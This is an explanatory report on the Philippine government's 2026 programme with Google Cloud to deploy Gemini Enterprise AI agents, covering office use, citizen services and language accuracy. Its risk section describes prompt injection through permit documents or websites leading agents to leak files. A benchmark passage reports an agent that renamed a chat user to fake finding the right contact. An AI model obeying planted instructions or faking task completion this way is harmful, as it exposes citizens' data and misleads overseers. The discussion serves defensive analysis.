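# The Philippine government's deployment of Google Gemini Enterprise AI agents

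## What did the Philippine government announce in June 2026?

On 22 June 2026 the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) and Google Cloud announced a multi-year programme to bring AI agents into public offices and, later, into the online services that citizens use. DICT is the ministry that leads the country's work on e-government, cybersecurity and internet access. Google Cloud is the part of Google that sells computing, software and AI to organisations. The two also announced a shared defence against cyberattacks on government agencies, and they linked the effort to Google's trans-Pacific subsea cables. Their target is for more than 200,000 public servants to be using Google's tools within 18 months, or by about December 2027.

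A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. At a large enough scale, this ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write computer code. Gemini is Google's family of language models. A language model only produces text on its own. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and operate tools, such as search or email, to carry out a task. The software runs each step the model proposes and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step until it marks the task as complete. A chatbot can tell a clerk how to look up a permit application, while an agent can look it up and, if its permissions allow, write to the applicant. This makes agents more useful but also riskier, because a model's mistake can end up in an official record or somebody's inbox.

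### The parties and their earlier dealings

Henry Rhoel Aguda was the secretary of DICT at the time, and the announcement carries his name and photograph. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had appointed him in March 2025 after the previous secretary, Ivan John Uy, resigned. Gita-Carlos (2025), writing for the state-run Philippine News Agency, reported that Aguda had been president and chief executive of UnionDigital Bank. A third body, the Procurement Service of the Department of Budget and Management (PS-DBM), operates the eMarketplace, an online platform where agencies buy goods and services, including cloud and AI software.

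DICT and Google Cloud called the collaboration "expanded", which fits Google Cloud's earlier dealings with the government. According to TNGlobal, Google Cloud said in 2025 that it had worked with the education, health and environment departments, and its software went on sale on the eMarketplace in March 2026. InsiderPH's *Gemini Enterprise brings agentic AI to Philippine workplaces* (2025) reported that Google Cloud opened Gemini Enterprise, the main product, to organisations in the Philippines in October 2025. The product combined the Gemini models with agents from Google and other firms behind a single chat interface. Agencies could therefore have bought these tools about three months before the June announcement.

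DICT and Google Cloud presented their work as advancing the Philippine Development Plan 2023–2028, the Marcos administration's medium-term plan for the economy and public services. They did not mention the E-Governance Act (Republic Act 12254), which bears more directly on DICT's job. The Act, which Marcos signed in September 2025, requires national agencies and local governments to move their services and internal processes online. It puts DICT in charge of that effort, whether or not DICT works with Google.

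### The three parts of the announcement

DICT and Google Cloud named the AI part of the collaboration "AI Agents for Public Sector". Public servants would get the Gemini Enterprise app, a workplace chat interface for searching their organisation's data and creating or using agents. They would also get Google Workspace, Google's suite of email, documents and other office software. For citizens, DICT plans to build its own agents on a separate product for developers, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and place them inside existing e-government platforms. Filipinos could then ask about an administrative procedure in a local language, by voice or text, and get an answer without reading through the documentation.

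The cybersecurity part is an alliance of government agencies under DICT's Cybersecurity Bureau. The alliance has deployed Google Cloud's Cybershield at the National Security Operations Center (NSOC), which monitors security events from those agencies. Cybershield combines threat intelligence, monitoring software and expert help.

The remaining part of the announcement concerns connectivity and is worded more loosely. In the press release, Google Cloud (2026) wrote that the collaboration "complements" the joining of trans-Pacific cables to land networks in the Philippines, along with laser links that send data through the air. Google and its partners are extending one of the cables, the Taiwan-Philippines-U.S. (TPU) system. DICT's contribution is the Luzon Bypass Infrastructure, a land corridor across the island of Luzon that can connect cable landing points. There is no mention in the release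 of the government buying or paying for a cable.

Aguda grouped all three under the label "Digital Bayanihan", after the Filipino custom of neighbours working together on a shared task. The label suits the political message, but it makes it harder to see that the three parts were at very different stages in June.

### Done, planned and illustrative

| Claim | Status on 22 June 2026 | Date given |
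|---|---|---|
| Agencies can buy Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace on the eMarketplace | Done | On sale since March 2026 |
| Cybershield runs at the NSOC | Done | None |
| Security teams from 56 agencies have joined and trained on Cybershield | Done | None |
| The alliance reaches 90 agencies | Planned | End of June 2026 |
| More than 50,000 public servants get the Gemini Enterprise app | Planned | None, "as a start" |
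| More than 200,000 public servants use Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace | Planned | 18 months, so about December 2027 |
| Agents answer citizens inside e-government platforms | Planned | None |
| A building official finds a month of pending permit applications with one question | Illustrative | None |
| An analyst has agents track fertiliser prices and draft a brief | Illustrative | None |

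On the AI side, the finished work amounts to a listing on a purchasing site where agencies can place orders. The listing does not show how many have done so, and DICT and Google Cloud gave no count of public servants who already had the app. The cyber defence alliance was further along. It had trained people in 56 agencies, and DICT was using it to protect the digital operations of the ASEAN summits, the meetings of Southeast Asian governments that the Philippines hosted from April to November 2026. Its next target was ambitious, with 34 more agencies due to join in the remaining eight days of June.

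The target of 50,000 users has no deadline and covers only the Gemini Enterprise app, where staff would work with agents. The target of 200,000 has a deadline, but it covers Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace together, and Google Cloud wrote that DICT's task is to "facilitate the use" of them. On a loose reading, an employee who receives a Google email account and never opens an agent would count towards the 200,000. DICT may intend to count only people who use both products, but it has not published such a rule. Until it does, reaching 200,000 would be weak evidence that 200,000 people work with AI agents.

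DICT also promised to track frequency of use, productivity gains, cost savings and user satisfaction. The release describes DICT as "continuing" to track these, which suggests that some measurement had begun by June. The announcement included no results and no baseline, such as how long a permit search takes today.

DICT and Google Cloud gave two office examples to illustrate the product. In one, a city building official asks the app to find all pending building permit applications from the past month for a barangay, the smallest unit of Philippine local government. The app gathers the answer from data sources that staff previously had to search one by one. This would save time if the city keeps those applications in digital form and has connected the systems that hold them, but DICT and Google Cloud did not name a city that has done either.

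In the economist's more ambitious example, a government analyst asks for continuous monitoring of fertiliser prices. Several agents browse hundreds of web sources, read internal archives, chart the trends and write a report with recommendations. A person reviews the report before the agents message the people concerned. DICT and Google Cloud did not say that a Philippine agency had tried this.

The sample topics for citizens were setting up a very small business, checking a health centre's schedule and finding out how to get disaster relief. These illustrate a planned service and are not a list of what will launch first. All three are requests for information. The announcement does not commit DICT to agents that approve business registrations or decide who receives aid, which would be a much larger step than explaining a form.

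### Where the coverage went further

Much of the press coverage stayed close to the release, but several outlets blurred what the government's deal covered, especially regarding the subsea cables. The summary at the top of Computer Weekly's *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* says the Philippine government itself is set to "upgrade subsea network infrastructure", and the article later says the partnership "brings major upgrades" to the country's cables. TechPilipinas, a local technology site, also listed upgrades to the country's internet infrastructure as one of the deal's three parts. Readers could easily conclude that the government had ordered cables from Google along with the software.

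The release's text does not support that reading, although the release partly invites it by giving connectivity its own section, level with AI and cybersecurity. The text uses the word "complements", which describes things that go on side by side. GovInsider's *Philippines' DICT to integrate AI agents in the government's digital platforms* identifies Google more clearly as the funder of the TPU extension. TNGlobal pointed out that Google Cloud had already announced in 2024 that it would extend the TPU cable to the Northern Mariana Islands, so Google's cable plans were under way two years before this collaboration and did not depend on it.

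News outlets also changed Google Cloud's account of who would get the app and when. Google Cloud wrote in its release that more than 50,000 public servants "will be equipped" with it. Computer Weekly wrote that they "are being equipped" and described them all as frontline staff, although the release also includes office workers. GovInsider wrote in its opening summary that more than 50,000 officers "can access" the tools, but in the body of the same article it wrote that DICT plans to roll the app out to them. The business news site Verdict wrote that public servants "have begun to access" the products through the eMarketplace. Some may well have done so, since the products had been on sale since March, but the release supports only the claim that the products were available to buy.

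In *DICT, Google to boost AI and cybersecurity in gov't services*, Pascual (2026) mistook users for trainees, writing that the partnership will train 50,000 public servants on the tools at first and 200,000 eventually. Aguda's statement did mention "upskilling programs", so some training is planned, but he didn't say how many people it would cover. A government could easily buy licences for 200,000 people and train far fewer, because a licence costs money, while teaching someone to check an agent's work takes hours away from their job.

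GovInsider understated one part of the announcement. It wrote that the Cybersecurity Bureau "would establish" the alliance, but according to the release, the alliance already existed. The article also says that DICT wants to put citizen agents into the national digital ID and its mobile superapp, which gathers government services in one place. The release mentions only "e-government platforms".

### What remained unpublished

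DICT and Google Cloud did not publish a contract, a total value or a list of the agencies whose staff would get the tools, and they did not name the 56 agencies in the cyber alliance. TNGlobal noted the same gaps at the time. It also found no detailed purchasing plans for individual agencies, no timetable for the first public-facing agents and no indication of which agency or platform would go first. It thought the results would depend on how agencies define permitted uses of data, check what the AI produces and keep people in charge of decisions that affect citizens. The announcement has little on these points beyond a promise of a "fully governed environment" and a mention of human review in the fertiliser example.

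There may be no single contract to publish. If each agency orders its own licences on the eMarketplace, the "multi-year deal" reported in headlines is closer to a statement of intent, and the actual commitments are in many separate purchase orders. That would explain the missing total, and it would mean that the figure of 200,000 depends on the budgets of agencies that DICT does not control.

Aguda is no longer in office to meet the target. Murcia (2026), in *Aguda resignation accepted; possible DICT successors emerge*, reported on 10 October that the presidential palace had accepted his resignation. Three days later Marcos appointed Robert Joseph de Claro, who had been running the Social Security System, the state pension insurer for private-sector workers. De Claro has a degree in computer science and chaired the insurer's information technology committee (Estrada, 2026, *Who is DICT's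 new chief Robert de Claro?*), so he is familiar with government software. He took office on 19 October. Newsbytes.PH's *New DICT chief vows to lower Internet costs, streamline licensing* (2026) reports that he pledged lower internet prices, better telecommunications services and faster licensing of internet providers. These early pledges are weak evidence of what he will drop, and there is no sign that he has cancelled the Google programme.

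By early December 2026, with almost a third of the 18 months gone, neither DICT nor Google Cloud appears to have published a count of public servants using the tools or a list of the agencies that have bought them. The numbers of licences bought, accounts opened and people using the app in an ordinary week can differ severalfold, and only the last would show that agents have become part of public servants' work. DICT said in June that it tracks frequency of use, so it should be able to supply that figure.

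## How would public servants use the AI agents?

Most public servants would sign in to the Gemini Enterprise app with a work account, type a request in ordinary words into a chat box and get an answer drawn from their agency's records. The app could also change a record or send an email if the agency has switched that option on. It can search only the systems that the agency's IT staff have connected to it.

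### Three products with similar names

| Product | Who works in it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise app | Office and frontline staff | Searches connected data, answers questions, runs agents |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Software developers | Builds, tests, hosts and controls agents |
| Google Workspace | Office staff | Provides email, calendar, documents, spreadsheets and chat |

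According to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026), Google renamed its developer platform, Vertex AI, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. It also merged Agentspace, a separate product, into Gemini Enterprise. Google's manuals still use the old names in places. For example, the permission that lets a clerk into the app has "agentspace" in its technical name.

Staff mainly use the app's chat box, which Google calls the assistant. It can search, summarise and carry out what Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise concepts* calls actions, such as creating a calendar event or editing a record in a connected system. Staff can also pick agents from a gallery or build their own for jobs with several steps. They can save a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, such as how to lay out a department's memos.

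The Agent Platform is for programmers. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview*, they can choose from more than 200 models, give each agent its own identity and permissions, and test it on simulated users before release. DICT plans to build its agents for citizens on the platform. Google also built the app on it, and any agent made there can appear in the app. DICT could therefore build one agent that explains permit rules and offer it to both clerks and citizens.

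Much of the output would end up in Google Workspace. An official could turn a brief from the app into a Google Docs file or a slide deck, or send it by Gmail. Agencies that use Microsoft's office software don't have to switch. Google added a single connection to Microsoft 365 on 19 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It covers email, calendars, Teams messages and shared files, and administrators choose which actions to allow.

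### What the October launch changed

On 8 October 2026 Google Cloud launched another product with a similar name, the Gemini agent. *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as 'universal agent for work'* (Li, 2026) describes it as a single agent that works in the Gemini Enterprise app, in Workspace and in other companies' services. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described the change as giving the software "objectives, not instructions". An official preparing for a meeting could ask for a briefing and leave the agent to find the emails, documents and latest figures, instead of requesting each one.

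The Gemini agent keeps one memory across phone, laptop and office software. It can also create "coworker" agents with their own storage and company email addresses. These agents see only the material users give them, according to Dotson (2026), in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*. An email address makes an agent easy to work with, but a government office would have to decide who is responsible for the agent's messages and whether citizens who receive them can tell that no person wrote them.

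The June announcement by DICT and Google Cloud included none of this, and Philippine agencies can't yet count on having it. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google limited the agent at launch to business customers in a private preview. No Philippine agency appears to have announced that it has access.

The ordinary app has also changed since June, and those changes matter more for now. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026) list the addition of voice input in September and a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October. Voice input is off until an administrator enables it, so agencies with the same licences may have noticeably different tools.

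### A building official looks for pending permits

The building official in the June release wants all pending permit applications in Barangay Central from the past month. A lot has to happen before the app can list them, most of it before the official types anything.

An administrator has to connect the permit system to the app. Google supplies ready-made connectors for widely used products such as Microsoft SharePoint, but a city's permit system may well be a local database or a program from a small supplier. The city then has to build the connector itself. Google Cloud's *Custom connector* describes one that fetches the documents and their permissions from the permit system, converts them into Google's format with a unique ID for each document, and uploads them to a data store that the app can search. Since August 2026, a city has also been able to connect its own system through the Model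 Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI software find and use the tools a system offers. Google leaves this option off by default.

For many connectors, the administrator can either copy the records or search them in place. Copying lets Google build an index so that the app can find matching records quickly. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* warns that searching in place may give worse results. However, copying puts the city's records on Google's servers, which raises the question of where government data may be stored.

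The app has to refresh its copy of the records to keep it current. By default, a partial refresh every three hours picks up new and changed records but not deletions. Those wait for a full refresh, which the administrator can schedule as rarely as once a week. Building officials can work with these delays if someone has explained them. For example, an application that reaches the permit system at 9 a.m. might not appear in the app until noon, and one that the city has deleted could stay on the list for days.

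The official then signs in. An identity provider, the service that checks who a user is, confirms the account, and the app uses that identity to determine which documents it may show. If Ana in the building office can open a file in the permit system and Ben in the tourism office can't, the same question should bring up the file only for Ana. Google Cloud's *Connect a data store to app and authorize Gemini Enterprise* describes another step, in which the user also signs in to the connected source. Sources that the app can only search and sources in which it can also act have separate buttons, so the official gets some warning that the app could change records.

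The official can now ask the app for pending building permit applications that concern Barangay Central and date from the past month. How well the app applies these conditions depends on how the city keeps its records. If status, barangay and date are in separate database fields, software can select every row that matches. If the applications are scanned forms, the app has to search their text, which may say "Brgy. Central" and may not include the word "pending". "The past month" could also mean either the last 30 days or the previous calendar month.

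Requests for "all" matching records cause the most trouble. Search software of this kind usually passes only the best-matching passages to the language model, because a model can read a limited amount of text at once and every passage adds cost. This works well for a question with one answer, such as the fee for a fence permit, but much less well for a complete list. If 140 applications match and the search passes on only 50, the model could list those 50, and the official couldn't tell from the list that 90 are missing.

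Grounding means that the model writes its answer from the retrieved records instead of from its training alone. The assistant attaches citations so that the official can open the application behind each line instead of looking it up by hand. A city that connects its permit system through its own MCP server has to set up these citations itself, which Google has allowed only since 16 October 2026.

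Finally, the official may want to act on the list, such as by emailing the applicants whose documents are incomplete. The app can do this only if an administrator has enabled the action for that system. The example doesn't include approving or rejecting a permit. An agency would be wise to keep that action off, since a wrong rejection can stop somebody from building a house, which is worse than an official losing some time to a wrong list.

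The city needs digital records, a connection to the permit system and correct access rights, and preferably dedicated fields for each application's status and date. Many offices may lack digital records. A city with paper files gets no benefit from the app until it has digitised them, which is a bigger job than buying licences.

A city that keeps its permits in one good database can probably answer the official's question with an ordinary filter, without a language model or the risk of missing records. The app is most useful where the application is in one system, the inspection report in another and the correspondence in somebody's email. DICT and Google Cloud seem to have had such a city in mind, because they wrote of "previously siloed data sources". They didn't estimate how many Philippine cities are in that position.

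### An analyst keeps watch on fertiliser prices

The permit request is similar to a search, because the official asks once, gets a list and decides what to do. The economic analyst's request is more demanding, because the agents must keep monitoring fertiliser prices, point out anomalies in the supply chain and cite sources in their brief.

In a search, the analyst reads the results and decides what to look up next, whereas an agent decides this itself. If it finds that the price of urea has jumped, it can look for news about exporters, then check the agency's archive for information on the last jump. It can also repeat the job using Workflow Builder, Google's tool for running a chain of steps on a schedule, so "continuously" probably means every morning or every week. Google declared Workflow Builder ready for general use on 3 September 2026, more than two months after the June announcement.

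Each added step is another chance for an agent to go wrong. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it has only about a 60% chance of getting ten steps right in a row, assuming errors are independent and go uncorrected. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why an agent that seems reliable in a short demonstration can do poorly on a long task.

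An agent tracking fertiliser prices could easily make small errors. One website may quote dollars per tonne and another pesos per 50-kilogram bag. A tonne is 20 bags, so an agent that confuses tonnes with bags is off by a factor of 20 and may report the difference as an anomaly. It may also treat last month's price as today's, or count five news articles based on one press release as five separate sources.

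Before any message goes out, the analyst would need to check the figures against their sources and review the list of recipients. A mistake missed at this stage may end up in an official price warning that fertiliser dealers and farmers act on.

DICT and Google Cloud didn't say whether the software enforces this pause or each agency has to build it into the workflow. It is also unclear whether someone reviews every brief or only the first few. An analyst who has approved thirty good briefs in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, and the agency should plan for that. The Gemini agent makes the problem harder because it is meant to let people hand over a whole task and return when it is finished, so the reviewer sees the product without having watched any of the steps.

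### What can go wrong, and what Google offers against it

An incomplete answer is probably the hardest failure to notice. Records can be missing because the index is out of date, because nobody connected one of the systems, because the search cut the list short, or because the official lacks permission to see some of the files. The official can use citations to check the records on the list, but not to find missing ones. An administrator can use Google's traces, which are logs of each step an agent took, to find out which sources the app searched. Since 2 October 2026, Google has also offered a preview feature that lets the app query some databases directly with the user's own credentials. This should suit a request for "all" records better than a text search. The simplest safeguard is for the official to compare the number of applications on the list with the count in the permit system.

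Language models also invent details. The app might give an applicant the wrong lot number, or describe an application as pending when the record doesn't show its status. Grounding is the main defence, and Google Cloud claims only that it helps to "reduce hallucinations" on the Agent Platform. That is a fair description, because a model can still misread a document it has been given and attach a correct citation to a wrong statement. The citation helps only if somebody opens it, and checking a brief based on hundreds of websites takes much longer than checking a list of 12 permits.

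Access rights that are too wide cause a different sort of harm. Suppose a personnel office has put disciplinary files in a shared folder that the whole agency can open, and nobody has noticed because nobody browses it. Once the app indexes the folder, the files are no longer hard to find, and any employee who asks about a colleague could see them. This could happen even though the app follows its permissions correctly, because the permissions themselves are wrong.

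Google provides several controls against this, but administrators have to set them up carefully. Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider* explains that administrators can turn on access control only when they create a data store, so anyone who forgets has to create a new one. An employee who moves to another office might also keep access to the old office's indexed files until the app next refreshes its user data, which can happen as often as every 30 minutes or as rarely as every seven days. Since 28 September 2026, administrators have been able to limit people to particular apps and data stores. Separate content policies, available since August, can block the app from showing sensitive material. Before connecting anything, an agency should check who can open its shared folders.

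Hostile instructions hidden in documents are the most worrying risk. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text in the same form, and it can't always distinguish instructions from content. An outsider can exploit this by planting text that the model treats as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Both examples in the release are exposed to it, because a building office accepts documents from anyone who applies for a permit, and the fertiliser agents would read hundreds of websites that the government doesn't control.

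The damage such an attack can do depends on what the agent can access and do. An agent that only reads public web pages can be misled into writing a bad brief, while one that can also read confidential files and send email could leak those files. *Gemini for Government* (Moon, 2026) says Google's main filter, Model Armor, provides "comprehensive protections" against prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, but Moon works for Google and gave no figure for how many attacks get through. On the Agent Platform, developers can also give each agent narrow permissions and route its tool calls through a gateway that enforces the agency's rules. Google Cloud was still adding to these controls in November, when *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presented the gateway together with new connections that let agents work in Workspace.

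Filters miss some attacks, so it is safer to limit what an agent could do after a successful attack. An agency could let the fertiliser agents read the web but not its confidential archives, or let them draft messages but not send them. Either restriction would make the agents less useful, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a government office, at least in the first year.

### How often do agents fail at office work?

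The better-known public tests of office agents give some idea of how often agents fail, though they didn't use Philippine records or the Gemini Enterprise app. *TheAgentCompany*, by Xu and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested agents in a simulated software firm with internal websites, shared files and a chat system in which language models played the other employees. The agents had 175 tasks in areas such as project management, personnel, finance and programming. In the 2025 version of the results, the best agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed about 30% of the tasks without help. In one failure relevant to any records office, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to contact in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match.

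*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025), a study from the software company Salesforce, tested AI agents on 19 kinds of sales and customer service tasks. Like permit office staff, the agents had to search records and apply rules to what they found. Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the request came in a single message, but only about 35% when they had to get missing details through further conversation. The agents also showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless instructed to protect information, and such instructions often made them worse at the task. This is a good reason to enforce access rights in the software rather than rely on the model to protect confidential information.

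In January 2026, Mercor, a company that supplies expert work for AI training, published *APEX-Agents*, which tested eight AI agents on 480 tasks from investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task required work across several files and applications. The best agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24% of the tasks at the first attempt.

These numbers probably understate what the app can do now, because all the models tested are older than Gemini 4 Argon and many of the tasks were much harder than finding a month of permit applications. The fertiliser brief is closer in difficulty to those harder tasks, so it would be sensible for agencies to start with simpler requests, such as the permit search.

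A city could also measure this itself at little cost. Its building office could run 50 past searches with known answers through the app and count the missing applications and wrong details. The measures DICT named in June include user satisfaction but no error rate, and staff could be satisfied with a list that leaves out a tenth of the applications.

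## Can AI agents answer citizens reliably in Philippine languages?

A current AI agent would probably answer most typed questions in Filipino about common procedures correctly. Its accuracy on spoken questions in Cebuano, Ilocano or Waray is much harder to predict, because the main published tests concentrate on Filipino and Tagalog. DICT also doesn't appear to have published an error rate for any language, although millions of people have used the government's AI tools.

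### What DICT planned and what is running

The office tools are for staff who can compare an answer with the file behind it, while the citizen agents are for the public. Google Cloud described the citizen agents as "replacing dense documentation with immediate, conversational support", in speech or text, inside e-government platforms. DICT and Google Cloud didn't name the languages or give an accuracy target.

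Each of their three sample topics would pose a different problem for an agent. Starting a micro-business involves national rules, which change slowly, and local permits and fees, which differ from town to town. An agent could easily give a market vendor in Iloilo the requirements for Manila. For a health centre's schedule, somebody at the centre has to publish it where the agent can retrieve it, and correct it when the doctor is away. Disaster relief is probably the hardest of the three, because agencies may have to issue or change the rules quickly after a disaster, and the agent's documents may still include the deadline from the last typhoon.

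The Department of Trade and Industry has already launched a chatbot called FAI on its business registration website to answer businesses' questions, according to InsiderPH's *DTI launches AI chatbot to improve frontline services nationwide*.

DICT's own assistant, eGovAI, is older than the June deal and is part of eGovPH, the government's mobile superapp. GIZGUIDE's *eGov AI "all-in-one" government assistant spotted* (2025) found it in the app in February 2025, unannounced and running on a Google language model under the name "Juan". It didn't work in the app when the site's staff tried it. Reddit users who got it working found that they had to specify that their questions were about the Philippines.

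On 21 September 2026, DICT launched new AI features in eGovPH. Aguda, then still secretary, said the department's own developers had built them on Gemini (Ronda, 2026, *Government launches AI on eGovPH superapp*). The features include language translation and are meant to automate government transactions, free to the user.

A Gemini-based government assistant was live in eGovPH by December 2026, but it is less clear whether this is the agent promised in June. Developers can use a Gemini model without Google's Agent Platform, and eGovAI was already doing so, or using some other Google model, 16 months before the announcement. DICT doesn't appear to have said that the September features run on the Agent Platform, that they answer only from official documents, or that people can speak to them. The government's page about the assistant, *Your All-in-One Government AI Platform*, advertises a translator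 for "multiple Philippine languages" without naming any. The tool it lists under "Speech" writes speeches for public occasions, rather than letting people speak to the assistant.

The government's new web portal, Gov.PH, could also host an agent. Nazareno (2026), in *Philippines to adopt BetterGov.PH as official gov't portal*, reported in October that DICT's e-government team was developing it with BetterGov.PH, a group of volunteer programmers. DICT doesn't seem to have announced an agent for the portal. GovInsider reported that DICT wanted agents in the superapp, eGovPH, and the digital ID, so eGovPH remains the likelier platform.

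The official usage figures are large but hard to interpret. Inquirer Technology's *DICT Usec. for eGovernment Dave Almirol at the eGovPH Hackaton* (2026), an article that DICT sponsored, reports that eGovAI had passed 10 million users and 200 million transactions by July. Those transactions seem to include translations, text extraction from documents and identity checks, so people could have asked far fewer questions. DICT put total eGovPH downloads at 40 million in April and 61 million in July, but the daily average of 80,000 to 100,000 in BitPinas' *DICT Usec* would add at most about nine million in three months. Either downloads jumped for a while or DICT counts them in more than one way.

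### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a woman in San Jose, in Antique province, asks her phone for the deadline to apply for typhoon relief. A typical voice service answers in four steps. Speech recognition software turns her question into text, and a search finds matching passages in official documents. A language model then writes an answer based on those passages, and speech synthesis reads it aloud.

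Now suppose the speech recognition picks up "San Jose" but misses "Antique". The Philippines has many towns called San Jose, and the search returns the relief notice for the one in Occidental Mindoro. The model summarises the notice accurately, and the synthetic voice reads out the deadline clearly. Every step after the speech recognition has worked as designed, and the answer correctly cites a real government page, but the deadline is wrong for her. Grounding can't catch the mistake because the summary matches the document the search returned.

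The agent could avoid this by repeating the place name and asking whether it is right. That takes a few seconds and requires the agent to detect that something is missing. The agents in Salesforce's customer service tests did much worse when they had to ask for missing details.

Transcription can also lose information when every word is right. In Filipino, "bukas" means "open" with the stress on the second syllable and "tomorrow" with the stress on the first, but ordinary spelling doesn't mark the difference. "Bukas ba ang health center bukas?" means "Is the health centre open tomorrow?", and a good language model can work that out from the word order. If a caller says only "Health center, bukas?", the stress makes the meaning clear, but the transcript is ambiguous.

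Mistaking one language for another causes stranger errors. A Cebuano speaker confused by a form may say "naglibog ko", but in Tagalog "libog" means lust. Software that assumes the speaker is using Tagalog may search for the wrong thing or block the question as obscene.

Many official documents are in English, which makes them harder to search with a question in Filipino. The software can translate the question first, or it can use a model that turns text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, whatever their language. Either way, it has to match "ayuda", the everyday word for government aid, with the term the agency used in its guidelines. The language model then has to produce an accurate Filipino explanation of the English passage without dropping a condition such as "one claim per household".

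Mistakes in the last step are fewer but harder for the listener to notice. Filipinos often tell the time with Spanish numbers, so two o'clock is "alas dos" and twelve o'clock is "alas dose". Someone who mishears a slightly unclear voice on a cheap phone could go to the office two hours early or late. Showing the time on the screen as well would help anyone who can read it.

Some newer models, including Gemini, accept sound directly and don't need a separate transcript. This keeps the stress on "bukas" and the hesitation in someone's voice. It can also make mistakes harder to trace, since DICT's developers may have no transcript to show where the model misunderstood the question.

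### Speech recognition in Tagalog and other languages

*SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) compares how well models transcribe Southeast Asian languages. It uses the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The best-known models had the following results on one set of recordings, Bloom-Speech.

| Model | Tagalog word error rate | English word error rate |
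|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 11% | 6% |
| Whisper large v3 | 12% | 4% |

Gemini's Tagalog figure comes from the test that gave it instructions in a Southeast Asian language. An 8% word error rate is good, but if errors fell at random, a 12-word question would still have about a 63% chance of containing at least one, compared with about 46% at the English rate. In practice, errors cluster in noisy or unclear recordings, so a smaller share of questions is affected. Many errors are also harmless. For example, "ng" and "nang" are different words that sound the same, and confusing them rarely changes what somebody is asking, but the word error rate counts that mistake the same as losing the name of a province.

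Smaller models did much worse, which matters if DICT or a local government wants a cheaper one. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3n, which Google lets anyone download, got 23% of Tagalog words wrong with English instructions and 58% with instructions in a Southeast Asian language. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an error rate above 300% with either kind of instruction, which is possible because words that the model adds but nobody spoke count as errors. BitPinas reports that local governments can use eGovAI to build their own bots and specialised language models, so answer quality could vary a lot between towns.

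Gemini's results in Burmese suggest that it may do poorly in languages with less training material. The same model that did so well in Tagalog got about three quarters of the characters wrong in Burmese on the same set of recordings. Burmese has its own script and isn't related to the Philippine languages, so Gemini may do better in Cebuano. But its good score in Tagalog is weak evidence of how it will perform in a language that nobody has tested.

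These models also predate Gemini 4, which has replaced Gemini 2.5 as Google's leading family and is probably better at Tagalog. However, noise on calls from a windy street or a crowded evacuation centre would raise the error rate.

### Reading and writing Filipino and Cebuano

*FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models on written tasks in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. Filipino, the national language, is based on Tagalog, while Cebuano is a separate language widely spoken in the central islands and Mindanao. Several models had trouble with reading comprehension and translation, both of which an agent needs to explain an English guideline in a local language.

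In the same tests, models trained specifically for Southeast Asian languages tended to underperform. The best of these, SEA-LION v3 70B, scored 61.07%. On this evidence, DICT's choice of a large general model is reasonable, though some governments pay for regional models partly because they expect them to do better on regional languages. SEA-LION's score combines results from a range of language tasks, so it doesn't mean that 39% of citizens would get a wrong answer about a permit.

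*Batayan* (2025) tested understanding, reasoning and generation in Filipino and also found large gaps between models. Native speakers guided its annotation because existing Filipino test material often reads like translated English. This matters when testing a public service, because a model can do well on stiff, translated sentences but poorly on the way people actually write. In the Philippines, people often mix Filipino and English in the same sentence and use abbreviations.

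Both papers came out in 2025, before Gemini 4, and the gaps they found have probably narrowed since. Only one covers Cebuano. Neither covers Ilocano, Hiligaynon, Bikol or Waray, which have millions of speakers each, or Maranao and Tausug, spoken in some of the poorest parts of the south. The country has well over 100 languages, and many have so little written material that people would have to write the questions before any test could begin.

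"Local languages" in the June release could therefore mean a few languages or many. A service in Filipino and Cebuano would fit the wording and be useful to a majority of the population. It would be less useful to an older Waray speaker in Samar, who may need the help more than an office worker in Manila does. DICT could clarify the coverage by publishing a list of languages and the error rate in each.

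### Wrong answers from public chatbots

There is even less evidence about whether government chatbots answer correctly, and most of it comes from journalists and users who tried them. After a state election in Negeri Sembilan, journalists at the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau asked the government's chatbot, MyGOV AI Chat, a few questions. It couldn't name the speaker of Parliament or give the election results, and referred them to Parliament's website and the Election Commission instead. It also wrongly named Aminuddin Harun, rather than Ismail Lasim, as head of the state government, apparently because its information was outdated.

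A few questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and SoyaCincau still thought the service was better than an earlier chatbot that had gone offline the year before. Someone who gets a link instead of an answer loses a few minutes, but a wrong name or deadline is more serious because the person has no reason to keep looking.

eGovAI's own record is similar but less well documented. YugaTech's *The eGovPH AI could start an automated future for the PH* mentions numerous user reports of glitches after the launch. DICT's developers had apparently not restricted the assistant to the Philippine context or to government matters. The article also shows a headline from the news site Bilyonaryo, according to which the chatbot answered local concerns with information about the US. These reports are older than the September features, which may have fixed the problem, and nobody seems to have published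 a systematic test before or after.

### Who would gain, and who could check

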